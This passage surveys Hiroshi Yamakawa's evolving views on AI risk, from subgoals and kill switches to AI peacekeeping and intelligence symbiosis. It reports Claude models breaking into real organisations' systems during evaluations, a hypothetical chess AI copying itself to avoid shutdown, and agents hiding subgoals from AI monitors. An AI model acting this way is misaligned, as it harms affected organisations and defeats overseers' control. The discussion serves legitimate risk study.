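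Kurihara's later article is stricter about goals. He explains that an automatic washing machine has only its maker's goal, while an autonomous system holds the goal itself and chooses actions to suit the situation. He says such a system must never be able to rewrite that goal. Yamakawa could agree if Kurihara meant only the main goal, but a ban on new subgoals would rule out what makes an autonomous system useful. Kurihara's own account of people allows for subgoals. He says people eat because they are hungry and do homework to avoid a scolding, and he traces all of this back to the single goal of staying alive.

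Nishida objected that it was too simple to equate autonomy with evil. Nobody had quite done so, and Yamakawa had said that the autonomous subordinate was the better one. Nishida also thought it dangerous to call AI a tool, because in the long run it would become more like a partner. A person with a tool may do wrong, and he wanted to bet that a person with an autonomous AI would do better, presumably because the AI would sometimes object. Nishida's hope and Yamakawa's fear both rest on the AI's ability to go beyond its instructions. Which of them is right depends on what the AI values, as Yamakawa in effect conceded when he returned to Article 9.

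Matsuo closed the session by naming security and the autonomy of AI among the subjects he wanted the committee to discuss in more depth.

### The argument in 2026

Some real cases now support Yamakawa's claim that autonomy is the greater danger. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the American company Anthropic disclosed that its general-purpose AI models, called Claude, had got into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. An assessment that September covered these incidents and a fourth. Anthropic explained that the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The company concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

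The incidents are very similar to the case of the subordinate who does more than his boss intended. They are less like the case of the child and the money, because the models were still pursuing the task they had been given, and the incidents can be explained without a new final goal. People also made the first mistake, by connecting the models. A less capable system with the same freedom could not have broken in, so the incidents do not separate autonomy from general ability as neatly as Yamakawa did in 2017. Such a separation was unlikely by his own reasoning, since he thought that useful autonomy needs generality first.

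In many other cases of harm, the AI's own initiative is not the main problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations using Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and biological misuse. One general model now serves both fraudsters and propagandists, who would once have needed separate tools. Yamakawa could reply that most of these are old harms on a larger scale, as he had predicted, but he gave too little weight to this effect of generality.

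Some dangers can arise without either property. Kurihara gives the example of flash crashes, in which share prices collapse within moments. Each trading program follows fixed rules and works as its makers intended, but when one sells heavily, the others react by selling too. A kill switch in each program might not help, since no single program has deviated from its rules. Yamakawa's claim is doubtful as a ranking of all the risks, but it is a sound warning about a kind of risk that was easy to overlook in 2017.

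His other claim, that nobody can stop AI development, is harder to test. Development has continued even though there are now proposals to limit or ban the most advanced AI. This is consistent with his claim, but also with the view that a halt is possible and governments have not seriously tried one. The proposals are evidence that people want a limit, but only an agreement that the main developers kept, with some means of catching violators, would count strongly against his claim.

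Even that might not refute his literal claim, because he spoke of stopping AI development as such, and a limit on the most capable systems would let most of the field carry on. It would still undermine his conclusion that experts should supply safer technology, which he drew from the difficulty of stopping everything without considering whether some things could be stopped. The profits he mentioned make any limit expensive, and the countries that Gal said would ignore a ban make it hard to enforce, but neither problem shows that a limit is impossible. Experts who accepted all his premises could still work on ways to verify a limit, which would also be technology that reduces risk.

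## Yamakawa's other public statements on long-term risk

Yamakawa had presented much of his argument to other audiences before the May 2017 panel, and he has continued to revise it since. On these other occasions he spoke for himself or for the WBAI, not for the Ethics Committee.

### Before the panel

In August 2015 the online magazine of Dentsu, a Japanese advertising company, published an interview with Yamakawa, *人工知能が人類を超える時、何が起きるのか?* (2015) ("What will happen when AI surpasses humanity?"). Much of it was about the technological singularity, the point at which AI begins to design AI cleverer than itself and no longer needs people to do so. Yamakawa expected the transition to last several years, perhaps more than ten, because AI would speed up human research well before it could replace the researchers. He hoped for a "soft" singularity, which people would notice only after it was over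 and which would leave nobody less happy.

Yamakawa was already making the argument about subgoals, which he credited to Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist. Omohundro had warned against giving a machine a plain goal and treating it as a tool. A program told only to win at chess might copy itself over the internet in case somebody switched it off, or try to obtain more computing power. Yamakawa said that hostility to humanity could itself become a goal somewhere along such a chain of subgoals. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he said that people should study how to control AI before it overtook them, and he was fairly confident that this could make the risk small enough.

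He also partly answered the liability question that Nishida would leave open in 2017. Yamakawa said that if the law let an AI own property, a self-driving car might pay compensation for an accident, and it might be able to explain the cause. But he doubted that destroying the AI would satisfy the victim's family, because he thought accepting punishment has value only when a living person does it.

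Yamakawa's work inside the JSAI left less on record about social effects. In October 2016 he wrote a technical article on learning generality from the brain for a feature that the Information Processing Society of Japan planned jointly with the JSAI. The article began from the difference between symbols, such as words, and patterns of numbers that have no fixed meaning individually. As the journal's editor he then planned the series "Singularity and AI", in which specialists would discuss the subject from a technical point of view. He told the Future of Life Institute that experts at its 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, had not agreed on when AGI would arrive, and that the media liked to stir up controversy. He thought the public would benefit from hearing specialists calmly explain their views, even if they disagreed.

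In the same interview, he described a panel on AI risks at the March 2017 government forum. Someone there, whom he did not name, said that autonomy is useful but risky in both a subordinate and an AI. Yamakawa himself suggested a network kill switch for AI that runs in the cloud. He repeated both the comparison and the suggestion in his answer to Gal two months later.

### Why he wanted AGI, and how soon

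Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute in an interview on 5 April 2017 that he wanted AGI chiefly because it would speed up science and the search for solutions to environmental damage and food shortages. He also wanted it to help people settle in space.

The WBAI's official goal was to achieve AGI by around 2030. That date was an average of estimates by people involved in the organisation, and close to the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of 2029. Yamakawa had been more optimistic, answering 2023 in a survey around 2011–12.

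Yamakawa thought AI might go from equaling one person to equaling all of humanity in a few days or a few months, whereas Kurzweil allowed 16 years. He based this partly on shogi, where one or a few programmers had taken programs from the level of the best players to well beyond it within a few years, without any breakthrough. He added that AGI would attract far more money than shogi did and could do AI research itself, with many copies working day and night. He acknowledged that a bottleneck, such as a shortage of electricity, could slow it down.

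This need not contradict the longer period he gave in 2015, which included the years when people still took part in the research, but it makes his confidence about control harder to sustain. If the last step takes days, nobody will have time to correct a mistake after seeing it, so the safeguards have to work beforehand. Yamakawa said it was not at all too early to work on safety, and he blamed the contrary view on "normalcy bias", the habit of assuming that things will stay all right because they have been so far.

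Modeling AI on the brain's structure was supposed to speed up development as well as improve safety. General intelligence is hard to divide into parts that separate teams can build, because its functions depend on one another. The brain provides a working example of such a division, and artificial versions of some parts already existed. Yamakawa said that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, could partially explain about half of the neocortex's functions. The neocortex is the brain's outer layer. For the sake of argument, he put the whole project at one-third complete.

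### The number of people who could end the world

Asked for the greatest risk of AGI, Yamakawa named an increase in the number of decision-makers able to destroy humanity. Advanced AIs that made their own decisions would add to that number. He compared the past to a large field where everyone carries a bamboo spear, and the future to a small room where everyone holds a bomb. Ten people in such a room might watch and trust one another, but ten billion could not. Because defences generally improve in response to new weapons, he thought periods when attack was ahead were inevitable.

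He suggested that one could calculate a "half-life" for humanity from this number, and mentioned a model with ten million people. The figures that follow are invented to show how it would work. Suppose each of the ten million has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the button in any given year, independently of the others. The yearly risk is then about

10,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 0.01

or 1 per cent, and humanity has an even chance of lasting about 69 years. If a hundred million people have the button, the same calculation gives about seven years, although nobody has become any more malicious. Yamakawa himself doubted that the exercise was worth much, because a realistic model would have to include all the people trying to stop the button from being pressed.

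He also expected AI to widen the gap between those who could use it and those who could not, and feared that the resentment would lead to war. He suggested a basic income as a possible remedy, perhaps 70,000 to 80,000 yen a month for everyone in Japan.

### Two objections to open, brain-like AGI

Yamakawa claimed two benefits for the WBAI's programme, shared human values and common ownership, but his own account of the greatest risk raises difficulties for both.

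If the danger grows with the number of people who hold destructive power, making AGI freely available seems to increase it by giving more people that power. Yamakawa did not directly address this objection in the interview. He predicted that international bodies, governments and companies would together control AI, and that some AIs would monitor others. He also argued that settling space would protect humanity by spreading it more widely than any weapon could reach. But he admitted that a good strategy for complete safety "remains elusive".

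Yamakawa saw openness as the answer to another danger, that a private owner might use the system for private ends. Measures against one danger can worsen the other, but a defender of the WBAI could reduce this conflict by separating development from release, so that many laboratories build and inspect a system together without letting everybody run it. In 2015 Yamakawa had said that the WBAI would disclose technical information "appropriately", which allows for withholding some of it, but he did not say what he would withhold or who would decide. Without such a rule, his case supports shared ownership of AGI but does little to support unrestricted access.

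The claim about values has a similar difficulty. Yamakawa feared that people might press the button, and those people all have human brains. A brain-like design might make a machine easier to understand, but people understand one another fairly well and still go to war. What learning programs come to value also depends a great deal on what they learn from, however they are connected. Yamakawa partly recognised this. His laboratory studied how children learn to understand the physical world, because he thought an AI would not develop as a human does unless it acquired knowledge as a child does. His example of shared values was an AI that looks after children and so has to understand their feelings, but a skilled manipulator also understands other people's feelings.

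Yamakawa himself had made the most damaging concession in the Dentsu interview. He said that the first human-level AGI should resemble the brain if his approach succeeded, but that the resemblance would not necessarily last once AI was designing its own successors. In 2017 he thought that step would take only days. If so, the safety gained from the resemblance might not last much longer, unless the first system chose to pass its values on.

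### Letting AI keep the peace

From 2018 Yamakawa increasingly looked to AI to solve the problem of too many decision-makers. In *Fundamental consideration on future society with speed tolerances* (Yamakawa, 2018), presented at that year's JSAI conference, he argued that technology was changing society faster than people could adapt its rules. He proposed letting AI decide some of those rules, within a certain range.

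Yamakawa (2019) published a fuller version as a journal article, *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society*. He proposed that AI should arbitrate human conflicts based on values that all of humanity shares. This requires that such values exist, that AI has a means of intervening, and that the AI system stays stable. In the article, he examined only the last condition, through a thought experiment in which humans send a group of AI agents to make another planet habitable.

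All the agents have the same final goal, but each works in its own surroundings and derives its own subgoals, including the preservation of its hardware, so their subgoals conflict. The agents cannot always reach one another, they do not all understand a goal in the same way, and checking every goal against every other takes too much computation. Yamakawa proposed a goal-management system. When two agents clash, a third judges which subgoal better serves the common goal, and both must obey its decision. In an emergency, the system can suspend an agent or shut it down.

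In May 2017, Yamakawa recommended that engineers detect dangerous subgoals and use a kill switch. In the paper, both became institutions that AIs would run among themselves. The paper makes this task easier by assuming that the agents never lie or betray one another. An agent that could hide a subgoal would defeat the arbitrator, and the paper has little on how to build agents that cannot hide one.

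It also undermines his earlier case for brain-like AI. Yamakawa argued that humans find peace difficult because they die irreversibly, need others of their own species to reproduce, and judge strangers' intentions by their looks. Software that engineers can copy and restart has much less reason to preserve itself. On this view, a machine's differences from people make it better at keeping peace. He still hoped that people could raise AI to share their values, as they would a foster child, but that hope depends more on how the AI is raised than on how closely it resembles the brain.

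### From control to coexistence

In their 2023 preprint *Life revolution scenario*, Yamakawa and Matsuo went considerably further, arguing that human intelligence cannot safely control ever more powerful technology. They proposed transferring technological leadership to a society of digital life so that life itself would last. The proposal was their own, not the Ethics Committee's, and it differs greatly from Article 9, under which AI would have to qualify for a place in human society.

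Yamakawa had expressed a similar idea in 2017, when he told the Future of Life Institute that, as a very personal view, "surviving intelligence" deserved to be preserved, whether in humans, in AI or in hardy organisms sent into space. He conceded that this would literally mean abandoning humanity. The view is also hard to reconcile with the goals he had set for AI in 2015, the happiness of everyone and the survival of humankind, because intelligence could survive without either.

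His later proposals returned to human survival, on the assumption that people would no longer be in charge. His 2024 article on brain-like AI as a bridge called for "mutual alignment", in which humanity and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, adjust to each other and recognise each other's sovereignty and dignity. Besides a practical reason, he gave the moral one that such an AI might react to its circumstances with something like pain, and that denying it any standing would then be discrimination. He had once expected brain-like AGI to be the first AGI, but now proposed it as a mediator that thinks in a human way at close to a superintelligence's speed.

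That June, in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa (2024) based a research programme on the premise that humanity cannot control superintelligence as it wishes. He allowed that the premise might be wrong, since somebody might discover a method of control or humanity might "boldly decide" to halt development. This was a small concession, because he had told the panel in 2017 that stopping looked nearly impossible, but he still called a halt difficult. He wanted the research as a last line of defence.

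In the programme, Yamakawa suggested making a superintelligence believe that humanity had various kill switches, so that it would prepare for attack and become more robust. The proposal shows how far his confidence in such switches had fallen. He warned that this kind of deception could destroy trust between humans and the superintelligence. The warning is well founded, because a superintelligence would probably discover the deception. He still proposed settling space as a long-term strategy, but now acknowledged that it might not help against a superintelligence that wanted to harm people. In August, Yamakawa (2024) expected superintelligence within the next decade.

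He took this position to a wider public in June 2025 with *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* (2025), a one-sentence declaration that humanity's most promising route is for humans, AIs and other intelligences to live together and protect one another's well-being. The early signatories included Satoshi Hase, the novelist from the Ethics Committee, and Roman Yampolskiy, an American computer scientist who argues that nobody can control sufficiently advanced AI. One reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving the control problem, since an uncontrolled one would eventually do something catastrophic. Another replied that the manifesto did not promise equality and was meant to help even if control failed. The first reader was right about the wording, because the announcement does advocate "equal coexistence with AI". The reply is stronger on substance,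 because an AI might turn out neither obedient nor hostile, and good relations could then matter a great deal.

Yamakawa changed his mind about competition too. In 2015 he had wanted Japan not to be left behind in AI. At a later meeting about the manifesto, according to *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*, he called for civilisation to move from a "race" for survival to "co-creation". Its foundation would be an "AI immune system", a worldwide network that detects harmful AI activity and isolates it or shuts it down. On 1 January 2026 he became chair of a new group for this work within the AI Alignment Network, a Japanese organisation where he is a director. In *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"*, Yamakawa (2026) wrote that the situation in which humanity could control AI one-sidedly as a mere tool was changing.

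That February Yamakawa defended the immune system in an essay that accepted Yampolskiy's conclusions in full. He argued that people are too slow to monitor a society of AIs but that AIs can monitor one another, and that an imperfect defence is much better than none. Many monitors are harder to deceive than one to the extent that they judge independently, as he noted, but copies of one model would tend to miss the same things.

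In May 2017 Yamakawa wanted to give AI a human-like ethical sense. By 2026 he thought human values were too contradictory and changeable to serve as a fixed standard, and he wanted AIs to develop norms from their shared interest in a stable society. Such norms might well last longer than rules that people impose. But a society of AIs could be peaceful and stable without caring about humans at all. Yamakawa left the question of what its survival would mean for humanity to a separate essay.
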